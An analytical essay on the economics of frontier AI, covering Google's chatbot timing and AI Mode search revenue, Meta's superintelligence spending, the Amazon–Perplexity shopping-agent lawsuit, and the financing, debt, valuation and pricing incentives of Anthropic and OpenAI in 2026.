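Executives talked to their own staff about reputation. At a meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report posted on Slashdot. Gizmodo attributes the same argument to Sundar Pichai. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Gaurav Nemade, the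 first product manager of Google's LaMDA chatbot, also said the company worried a lot about its reputation. He had left Google by then, so he had less reason to make excuses for it.

It is hard to tell whether Google held back its chatbot to protect its reputation or its revenue, because a large company with a trusted search engine has more of both to lose than a start-up. If reputation had been the only concern, Google would have released the chatbot once its answers were accurate enough, even without a competitor. The replacement effect predicts that Google would have kept waiting. ChatGPT was released before these predictions could be tested.

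Pichai then declared a "code red" and stopped the work of numerous groups to deal with the threat, according to Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT*, which cites the New York Times. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a test version of its own chatbot (Fortune, 2023). This closely matches the example of a company with a chatbot ready, which no longer had any reason to wait once a rival had launched.

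Google probably delayed its chatbot because it underestimated how soon a rival would launch one or how popular it would be. A "code red" would be an unlikely response if the delay had been working as planned, and critics found the first version of Google's chatbot inaccurate and rushed. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* reports that Pichai has since described the delay as strategy and compared it to Google's late but successful entry into other markets. He may be partly right, since Google did catch up.

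### What AI answers have done to search revenue

Google Search now offers AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a separate way of searching by conversation. AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users by the time of Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

In May 2025 a Google executive claimed that searches with AI Overviews earned money "at the same rate" as the same searches without them, but ads in AI Mode earn less than traditional search ads. Google's search revenue grew 19% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads* quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributing part of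 the latest slowdown to "the lower monetization we were seeing" in AI Mode.

He gave other causes, of which exchange rates were the largest. Some Asian retailers had also cut their advertising after a change in EU import rules, and the football World Cup had raised spending in the second quarter. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, added that search had grown unusually fast in late 2025, which makes later growth look slower.

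Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* estimates that exchange rates explain one or two of the five percentage points by which growth slowed between the second and third quarters. The author runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so he or she benefits if AI Mode is important. But the estimate looks reasonable, because exchange rates changed Alphabet's total revenue growth by no more than a point or two.

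A five-point slowdown reduces quarterly search revenue by about $2.8 billion, or by $1.7–2.3 billion excluding exchange-rate effects. AI Mode caused only part of that smaller loss, along with the World Cup, the retailers and the harder comparison, so the extra loss from AI Mode since the second quarter was probably less than 4% of search revenue. Its total effect could be larger, because AI Mode may already have been reducing revenue before then.

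Google also says that most AI Mode queries are additional searches that people would not otherwise have made. This can't be true of all of them. An additional search adds revenue if it earns anything, so AI Mode could have slowed growth only by replacing some ordinary searches.

Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn 10 cents each, or $10 in total. AI Mode then brings in 30 queries, of which 20 are additional and 10 replace ordinary searches. The remaining 90 ordinary searches earn $9. If each AI query earns 4 cents, the total rises to $10.20, but at 3 cents it falls to $9.90. Google can therefore earn much less from each AI query without losing revenue, provided that AI Mode mainly creates new searches. It hasn't published the figures needed to check this. It also hasn't explained how it counts queries in a conversation, so the record growth in searches may partly reflect follow-up questions.

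So far, launching AI answers seems to have cost Google closer to 4 than to 40. Search revenue is still growing, which makes Google's earlier fears look exaggerated. But AI Mode is still optional. If many users switched from ordinary results to AI conversations, Google could lose much more, unless it learns to sell adverts in those conversations. It is already extending AI Mode adverts to ten more countries.

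### Meta's reasons are harder to find in its adverts

The replacement effect is weaker at Meta than at Google. People rarely open Instagram to compare washing machines, so a Meta chatbot would replace few of the company's advertising sales. A rival's chatbot would also do less direct damage to Meta, though it could still take up time people would have spent on Instagram. Protecting advertising sales therefore gives Meta less reason than Google either to hold back a chatbot or to launch one.

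Meta's spending on general AI has nevertheless grown enormously. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta used to treat AI as one of many bets. After its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg decided that AI was "foundational to the entire company". Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

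In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast episode with Zuckerberg and Wang about Meta's latest model, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 the company was preparing to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" although "we haven't seen the models yet". Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). If Meta had wanted only to improve its adverts, it would have been much safer to spend the money on its recommendation models, whose gains are more predictable.

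The decision may have been less reckless than it sounds. Meta can use a data centre for adverts and feeds if the general models disappoint, and guests on a podcast about a successful new model have an incentive to tell a dramatic story. Because data centres can serve either purpose, Meta's total spending is a poor measure of its ambition to build general AI. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a plan to spend over $600 billion in the US in three years as an investment in superintelligence, but much of the computing will probably serve adverts.

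Muse Spark, the new division's first model, suggests that Meta has more than one motive. It came with a shopping feature that turns posts by brands and creators into recommendations, which is useful to a company that sells adverts. Meta also acknowledged that the model was weaker at programming and planned to invest more in this, according to *Meta разработи първия си AI модел за 14 млрд. долара*, an article on the Bulgarian business site Business Novinite. Programming ability does little for an Instagram feed, but it helps Meta's own engineers, and outside customers will pay for it.

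Meta let developers download its Llama models, but not Muse Spark. Financial Express' *From Meta’s $14.3 billion bet to clash with Mark Zuckerberg* interprets this as a move towards products that bring in revenue. Keeping a model private allows a company to charge for access, which would give Meta some income that doesn't depend on advertisers. Such income can't yet justify the cost, because Meta still earns very little from anything other than advertising. Wang also said that some later models would be open, so Meta has not committed entirely to charging.

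Press reports describe disagreement inside Meta about what its models are for. Financial Express, citing the New York Times and Business Insider, describes a new applied engineering division that would turn AI research into features for Meta's platforms. Several teams that had reported to Wang were to move in the reorganisation. People close to the discussions said Wang had pushed for more investment in the underlying models.

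An advertising company with a frontier lab could easily have this kind of dispute, because product managers may want better feeds and adverts now while researchers want to catch up with other labs first. But the accounts of Meta's dispute are anonymous, and a division that builds product features does not necessarily serve advertisers. Bosworth has taken a fairly mild position in public, telling Kantrowitz that a state-of-the-art model was "super important" but that Meta also needed good products, distribution and a good consumer experience. He and Wang could agree on that and still disagree about who should get new chips first.

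### Agents that don't look at adverts

A shopping agent is software that finds and buys things on someone's behalf. If a person asks for the cheapest two-person tent with good reviews, the agent reads the listings, compares them and buys one. If the agent ignores where a listing appears on the page, a tent maker that paid to be at the top gets little for its money and will probably bid less next time.

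Amazon, which sells adverts in its online shop, is already in court over one of these agents. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of entering accounts covertly and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity is Amazon's opponent in the case, but the commercial conflict exists whether or not it motivated the lawsuit.

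A federal judge temporarily banned the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, and an appeals court overturned the ban in August. The appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law, because it was Perplexity's users who "accessed" the site, and that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

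The court overturned only a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent, and Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore overstates the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents.

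Google probably stands to lose more from shopping agents than Amazon does. When an agent buys a tent on Amazon, Amazon may lose the advertising money but still earns something from the sale. If the agent goes straight to a shop's website without a Google search, Google earns nothing. Meta is less exposed than either, because many of its adverts reach people who weren't shopping.

The advertising companies are building agents themselves. Pichai wants Google to make bookings and purchases for people and plans to bring these features to Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*. Zuckerberg has also promised agents that carry out tasks for Meta's users. A company that owns the agent can decide whether to show sponsored products, or charge shops a commission instead. This is an example of Gilbert and Newbery's argument, because the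 incumbent is investing in the product that threatens it. Building agents also gives advertising companies a reason to build fairly general models, since a shopping agent has to cope with unfamiliar websites and vague instructions, though it doesn't need to do original mathematics.

### Telling the motives apart

A company defending its adverts and a company that wants general AI for its own sake would both spend heavily on data centres. Both would also have released a chatbot after ChatGPT. Other choices are more informative:

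| Choice | Defending adverts | Wanting general AI | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to release a chatbot | After a rival, or when one seems likely | As soon as it is good enough | Google waited for a rival |
| Default search page | Ordinary results until AI answers earn as much | AI answers earlier, at a loss | Google keeps ordinary results |
| Rivals offer better models | Rent them and keep a decent substitute | Build a frontier model anyway | Meta rents and builds |
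| Use of computing power | Mostly adverts, feeds and shopping | A large share for abilities with no use in adverts | Meta trains frontier models but doesn't publish the split |

A company might also make the choices in the third column simply to sell AI. Investment in programming and research abilities shows that executives have aims beyond advertising, but it doesn't prove that they care about general AI itself, because businesses pay for tools with these abilities.

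Google's behaviour fits a company defending its search business while its cloud computing business grows. Meta's is harder to explain this way, because its adverts faced a smaller threat and it could have continued renting models. Part of the explanation is probably Zuckerberg, who has the votes to pursue aims that a more cautious board might reject. A fall in Meta's advertising revenue would be a good test. If general AI were mainly a way to protect the adverts, Meta would probably cut frontier model training before it cut its ranking models.

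## What do investors, lenders and suppliers expect for their money?

If Anthropic's value tripled next year, someone who owned $100 of its shares would have $300. Someone who had lent $100 towards its chips at 5.75% interest would have $105.75, the same as if the value had not changed. Lenders want Anthropic to keep paying its bills for several years, and a breakthrough in AI would add almost nothing to their return. Shareholders want growth, so even a small chance of a breakthrough is worth something to them.

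A supplier that buys shares also wants orders. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. Assuming AMD makes a profit of 25 cents on each dollar of those sales, it would earn $5 billion, enough to cover its loss if the shares became worthless. AMD can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an ordinary investor would, so its purchase is weaker evidence that they are worth the price.

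Funds backed by governments may want access to the technology as well as a return. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round in November 2026. The week before, OpenAI had signed a deal to provide AI agents to Abu Dhabi's national oil company, supported by computers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). The timing is consistent with MGX wanting access, but it doesn't show that the investment led to the deal. Evidence that state-backed funds influence the labs themselves is harder to find. The funds of Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025 alongside a Canadian teachers' pension plan and many others, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025), and they may have wanted only financial returns, like the pension plan.

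### Two listings and a postponement

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power and chips, so about two-thirds of the round came from its suppliers.

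OpenAI had been preparing to list on the stock market, but Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview, citing safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later added that listing now could pressure the company to put investors' expectations above safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). OpenAI returned to private investors instead, seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $15–20 billion after AI shares fell. It had raised $15 billion by mid-November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

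Many private investors were happy that OpenAI delayed its IPO, because it gave them longer to buy shares before the public could. Greg Martin, whose firm arranges such purchases, said in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) that he would rather invest in SpaceX at a $50 billion valuation than wait until it reached $1.75 trillion. SpaceX listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November. The table uses listing figures from The Tech Portal and share prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

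| | OpenAI | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Private rounds, March and November | Listed 12 June | Listed 19 November |
| Money raised | $122 billion, then $15 billion | $85.7 billion | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale |
| Value of the company | $852 billion, then $1.25 trillion | $1.77 trillion | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with shares still to be issued |
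| Offer price | None | $135 | $83 |
| Price on 30 November | None | $137.92 | $106.45 |

Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion and existing shareholders received the rest, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold $280.4 million worth, as Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reported. All seven co-founders had planned equal sales, and seven sales of that size account for all 23.6 million shares. Amazon, Google and the venture capital funds therefore seem to have sold nothing in the offering. They may expect the shares to rise further, or they may have wanted to avoid pushing the price down with a large sale.

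AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately at the offer price, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. All seven make chips or sell computing, so companies that profit from Anthropic's spending provided nearly a quarter of the $107.3 billion it raised in the IPO and private sale combined.

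The best figure for Anthropic's spending commitments is $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, from its prospectus as amended on 10 November. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A draft prospectus from September gave at least $518 billion for computing. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) pointed out that this total combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

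About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate in October was $81 billion, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. Its suppliers and lenders are therefore relying on it to keep growing quickly.

### From Google to Anthropic and back

In April 2026 Google committed up to another $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion immediate and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $111.1 billion on Google's computing between April 2026 and July 2033, and must pay Google the difference if it uses less.

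Suppose Google invests $10 in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it all on Google computing that costs Google $6 to provide. Google gets its $10 back as revenue, records a profit of $4 and still owns $10 of shares. It has spent only $6 in cash, so in effect it has paid for the shares with computing, at a 40% discount. The deal is not improper, and Anthropic gets computing it can use, but the $10 of revenue is not evidence of outside demand.

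Google also gains when Anthropic's value rises. As Anthropic uses the computing to grow, investors value it more highly and Alphabet records a profit on its stake. Google held a non-voting 13.7% stake in Anthropic after the listing, and each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.8 billion to the stake's value, according to Asianet Newsable. The stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. That rise added about $59 billion to the value of Google's stake, more than five times its cloud division's operating profit for the whole third quarter.

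Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It owns 14.7% of the company, and its stake could rise to 23.8% if it exchanged all its convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares). Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing by April 2036. Microsoft and Nvidia committed smaller sums to Anthropic in late 2025, $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, and Anthropic has since agreed to spend $31.4 billion with Microsoft.

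Most of the money for Google's computing has to come from sources other than Google, however. Even the full $40 billion from Google would cover only 36% of Anthropic's $111.1 billion commitment. Anthropic's customers now pay it more than it spends on computing, but this is recent. In 2025 its computing cost $7.3 billion, according to Mint, well above the $4.58 billion of revenue reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.9 billion on computing from all suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). By Mint's figures, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it had not yet been billed for most of the computing it had committed to buy.

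OpenAI depends much more on its investors than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before counting shares given to staff, so customers covered less than half of the roughly $21 billion it spent. Amazon's and Nvidia's sales to OpenAI are therefore weaker evidence of outside demand than Google's sales to Anthropic.

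These loops could make a downturn worse for Google. If Anthropic's customers left, Google would lose cloud revenue and much of the value of its stake at the same time. It might also have to pay rent to the owners of five data centres, because it has promised to cover part of their lenders' losses if Fluidstack, which leases the buildings for Anthropic's use, stops paying. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that losing access to their computing could harm its business.

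### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the $34.5 billion loan that is buying Google's chips for Anthropic. The lenders divided the loan into parts with different risks, which Epoch AI describes:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Protection in a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Repaid before B, with support from Broadcom |
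| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with support from Broadcom |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no support |

If Anthropic stops paying its rent, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom then pays them what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Suppose Anthropic defaults while it still owes the whole $34.5 billion. If the chips sell for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders recover their $30 billion and the B lenders get the remaining $2 billion. If the chips sell for only $15 billion, Broadcom pays another $15 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders lose everything. Broadcom bears most of the risk, because the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion.

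The interest rates suggest how likely lenders thought a default was. The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. If B lenders would lose everything in a default and A2 lenders would lose nothing, a default chance of about 2.5% a year would give both the same average return. If B lenders would recover half their money, that chance would be about 5%. Lenders usually want extra return for taking a risk, so they probably thought the chance of default was lower than these figures. They seem to have expected Anthropic to survive, and their interest payments don't depend on its building general AI.

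Lenders have since taken on more risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal for more Broadcom equipment, which banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to in October. After a default, Broadcom would pay only the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If Anthropic's equipment company owed $60 billion and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion, unless they could recover more from Anthropic. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that Google's chips are harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. Google's chips would probably sell for especially little after a collapse in demand for AI, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to default.

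Broadcom has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The usual interest rate would be 9%. If Anthropic missed certain revenue targets, the rate would rise to 13% and Broadcom could exchange the debt for shares at 15% below their market price. That exchange would leave Anthropic's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company after its revenue had already fallen short.

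### What does a $1.5 trillion valuation assume?

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the work of knowledge workers, such as programmers, lawyers and accountants, was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025, about a third of everything the world produces. The figure estimates the value of that work, which is very different from what anyone would pay for AI. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* notes that such figures are not sales forecasts, and that SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion before its own listing.

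AI companies could earn a great deal from a small part of knowledge work. If AI made knowledge workers 10% more productive, the gain would be worth $4 trillion a year. If AI companies collected a quarter of that, their combined revenue would be $1 trillion a year. The workers would still have their jobs, and the companies would not need to build artificial general intelligence.

Anthropic's valuation requires even less. If investors will pay 25 times a company's annual profit, a value of $1.5 trillion requires $60 billion in profit. If Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs $240 billion in revenue, which is three times its October run rate but only 0.6% of $40 trillion.

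That calculation leaves out the return investors want while they wait. If they want 10% a year and Anthropic takes four years to get there, the company must be worth about $2.2 trillion by then. It would need about $350 billion of revenue, or 0.9% of the $40 trillion. Professional estimates are similar. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, and the investment bank Oppenheimer forecasts revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028.

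Some valuations assume much more capable AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion in October. He assumed that its revenue would reach nearly $1 trillion by 2036 and that AI could replace highly paid office workers as well as help them, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026). His scenarios ranged from $4.04 trillion to nothing. He later reduced his main estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, and said that the estimate being so close to the offer price "terrifies me", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

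A high valuation therefore doesn't prove that investors expect general AI or that they don't, because the price averages many possible futures. If Anthropic had a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth about $560 billion, the average would also be $1.5 trillion, so two investors could pay the same price for different reasons.

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the largest companies on a stock exchange, whatever its managers think of each company's prospects. The research firm Intropic expected such funds to buy about 28% of the Anthropic shares on offer.

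Anthropic is much more ambitious than these calculations require. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or building AI that improves itself. An investor could ignore this plan and buy the shares because businesses pay for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the evidence for that simpler case is uneven. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found the prospectus's customer case studies impressive in software and life sciences but much less so in other fields, which make up most of the $40 trillion.

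### How share prices reacted

Shareholders have often sold when spending on AI grew faster than the cash it produced, as they did with Meta in July. Alphabet's shares fell 11% in after-hours trading in October, when the company missed profit forecasts and reported negative free cash flow.

Shareholders also sold when it looked as though the companies might have to build less. Technology shares fell sharply the day after the Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, because investors feared new restrictions on data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. Shareholders seem to want the spending to continue, provided that it pays, since they might have welcomed a limit if they had just thought the companies were building too much. But chipmakers would lose orders under any limit, so a fall in technology shares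 as a whole doesn't necessarily show what Meta's or Alphabet's own shareholders would prefer.

Daily share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect in the long run. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50. They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The next day the Nasdaq Composite, an index of American technology and other shares, lost about 5%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Fell About 20% From Its First Trade* (2026). Within two weeks Anthropic had lost and regained about $500 billion of market value, though its customers and models can hardly have changed that much.

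The prices that large investors negotiate are probably more informative. These investors got OpenAI to lower its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and some pressed Anthropic to accept far less than the $2 trillion it had hoped for. They then ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as were available. They appear optimistic about AI but careful about the price, much as investors are with any fast-growing industry.

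### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

A pension fund or index fund that owns part of nearly every large company can lose money when an AI company damages other businesses, unlike an investor who owns only the AI company. Some people conclude that such funds should want AI companies to be cautious.

Suppose a lab could add $100 billion to its value by releasing a model early, but the release would have a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage to other companies, or $200 billion on average. An investor who owns 5% of the lab and nothing else would gain $5 billion from the early release. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain the same $5 billion on the lab but lose an average of $10 billion on the others, so it should want the lab to wait.

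But the fund also shares in AI's benefits to other companies. If the early release made those companies $150 billion more valuable through higher productivity, the fund would gain $2.5 billion overall and should want the lab to hurry. The argument for caution depends on the harms exceeding the benefits, and people who disagree about AI's dangers will disagree about that too.

A fund also has no financial reason to worry about harm that doesn't reduce company profits. If AI replaced office workers, companies would pay less in wages, which might even raise the fund's returns. Its savers might care about this, since many of them have jobs, but any wages they lost would not appear in the fund's accounts.

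Funds also have practical reasons to stay quiet. Index funds compete on low fees, and one that paid for a campaign for safer AI would bear the whole cost while rival funds holding the same companies got most of the benefit. Slowing a single lab could also send its customers to another. OpenAI isn't on the stock market, and shares in several of the listed companies carry few votes or none. Index funds also hold more of the largest companies, including Amazon and Alphabet, which were together worth $6.28 trillion in mid-November, so people who save through these funds already have a lot of money that depends on AI's success.

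The argument is more convincing for financial losses, which fall directly on investors. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that guarantees from suppliers may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom's guarantee makes the A2 loan safer for a lender with no other connection to the company, but a pension fund that owns both Broadcom shares and part of the loan is partly insuring itself.

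## What do paying customers want, and how does that steer development?

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. About a quarter of it came from five customers, according to Financial Express (2026), an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Someone with a $20 monthly chatbot subscription paid $180 over the same period, so Anthropic would need more than nine million new subscribers to replace the average revenue from one of the five.

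### Businesses, subscribers and governments

PitchBook put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80% in June. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Over 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. If each had spent only the minimum for its group, the total would be about $5 billion, so most of the money probably comes from customers who spend far more.

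Two customers together supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, though no single customer supplied more than 10%, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Many observers think the two are SpaceX and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic depends on competitors to reach other customers too. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through the online marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These companies could promote their own models ahead of Claude.

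OpenAI began with the mass market. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users when OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June, and the company had reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March. Even if all that revenue had come from $20 monthly subscriptions, only about one weekly user in nine would have been paying. Some of the revenue came from adverts, and OpenAI said that spring that businesses supplied a little over 40%.

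Individual subscribers matter to Anthropic partly as a way of reaching their employers. The company calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus, because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. Governments buy much less than businesses do, but they can put pressure on a lab in other ways.

### Payment by use and payment by the month

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and the company expects this to continue. Labs measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

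Anthropic's computing cost 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). More than half of that computing went to research and development, so serving customers probably cost less than 28 cents per dollar of revenue. The table uses a price of $10 per million tokens and a computing cost of $2.50, which are round numbers for illustration, not any lab's actual figures.

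| | Tokens | Customer pays | Computing cost | Left for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, paid by use | 2,000 | $0.02 | $0.005 | $0.015 |
| Long programming task, paid by use | 2 million | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Light subscriber, one month | 1 million | $20 | $2.50 | $17.50 |
| Heavy subscriber, one month | 20 million | $20 | $50 | −$30 |

The programming task leaves the lab with a thousand times as much money as the short question. The customer may be happy too, if a programmer would have charged $100 for the same work. Charging by use therefore gives a lab a strong reason to train models that can work for hours without help. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, makes a similar point in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. He says that as customers use more agents for more steps, each task takes more tokens, and customers pay Anthropic more. The Tribune's *Anthropics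 IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it aims to move from conversation to AI that can independently carry out complex professional tasks.

Under this pricing, if a new model could do the programming task with one million tokens, the lab would keep $7.50 instead of $15 and would need to sell twice as many tasks to make up the difference. The lab also gets paid for failed attempts, so if the model succeeds four times out of five, the customer pays an average of $25 for each successful task. A lab without competitors would have little reason to reduce token use or failures quickly.

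But labs have competitors, and their customers can leave quickly. Rolfes calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual", because customers tend to come back but many haven't promised to. Forrester, a consultancy, reported in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations had already cut back because of the cost. It expected Anthropic to make its programming tool cheaper to run before making it more capable. Anthropic advertised its November models for their speed and lower cost, so competition seems to be limiting the incentive to waste tokens. Labs also have a reason to stay close to the frontier, since customers can send their next task to a better model.

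A flat subscription reverses these incentives. At the assumed costs, the lab loses money on any subscriber who uses more than eight million tokens a month. If 20% of subscribers are heavy users and the rest are light users, the average computing cost is $12 and the lab keeps $8 per subscriber. If the heavy users grow to 40%, the average cost rises to $21.50 and the lab loses $1.50 per subscriber. Agents could easily cause this shift, because they use tokens while their owners do other things.

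The most profitable subscriber is one who uses the product a little and never cancels. A light subscriber who stays another year is worth another $210 to the lab. Labs therefore have a reason to build features that make leaving inconvenient, such as a memory of past conversations, but not to encourage very heavy use. They can limit heavy use or charge extra for it. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear.

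A lab might still accept some losses on heavy subscribers. In this example, it would lose $36,000 a year on a hundred of them. But if one of them persuaded an employer to spend $100,000, the lab would keep $75,000 after computing costs.

### The turn to coding

Programming suits usage-based pricing better than almost any other work. Programmers are expensive, the tasks are long, and customers can often check the result by running the code. Automatic tests also help labs train their models, because a computer can grade millions of attempts without a person reading them.

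Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion a year later. The company attributes its growth partly to Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, a similar product for other office work. According to the Los Angeles Times article, Claude Code took Anthropic past OpenAI.

OpenAI had meanwhile put money into various other projects, including video generation and shopping. Earlier in 2026 it shut down or delayed several projects and concentrated on making its own programming agent, Codex, more widely available. This is probably the clearest case of customers redirecting a frontier lab. Although OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, Anthropic had the customers willing to pay large bills.

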